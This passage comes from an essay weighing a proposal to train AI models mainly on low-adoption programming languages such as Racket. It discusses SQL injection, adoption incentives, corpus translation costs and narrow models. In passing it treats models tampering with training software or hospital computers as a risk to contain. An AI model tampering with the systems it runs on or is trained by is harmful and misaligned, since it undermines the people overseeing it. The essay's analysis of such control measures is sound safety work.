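(query-rows db "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = $1" name)
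```

The first inserts the customer's text directly into the command, so a customer who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can change what the command does. The second sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a name. A model can learn what to avoid from English descriptions of this attack, and it needs only a few Racket examples to learn the safe form. Ordinary Racket code also doesn't have the buffer overflows that make C programs vulnerable.

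But a restricted model could write insecure code for other reasons. If it learned only from scarce natural code, it would make more mistakes of every kind, including security mistakes. It might also write its own login system or encryption because its language has no well-tested library for them, and programmers often get these wrong. If the developer also adds a security filter, the original objection applies.

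### Who would adopt it

A developer that restricted its main model would lose programming customers to competitors that hadn't. The public would gain little, because those customers would use someone else's unrestricted models. A filter for offensive security would probably drive away fewer customers, since most never need what it removes. A law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but customers still couldn't use the models for most programming, and governments would also have to enforce the law abroad.

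The restriction also has direct costs. Filtering works best from the start of pretraining, so a developer that wanted to sell both restricted and unrestricted models would have to pretrain two models. It can make most other specialised models by fine-tuning a single pretrained one. The translated version also requires a translated corpus. At Bun's price, and assuming 40 bytes a line, translating the 60 GB of Python in StarCoder's data would cost nearly $500 million. A developer would use a much cheaper method, such as small models with automatic tests, but the total could still be large.

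A company that relies on AI for its own programming would want to keep an unrestricted model for internal use. That model would have access to the company's training software, which the proposal is meant to protect. Restricting the model sold to the public would not protect the software from the internal one.

The incentives are much better for narrow models. A hospital that wants summaries of patient notes loses nothing if the model can't write Java, and may prefer a model that would struggle to tamper with the hospital's computers. If Zhao and colleagues' results hold for larger models, the model's general knowledge wouldn't suffer much. But many narrow models don't need to program at all, so their developers could leave code out of the training data. A low-adoption language makes most sense for a job that requires some programming but little contact with existing software, such as running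 statistical analyses in Julia on data someone else has prepared.
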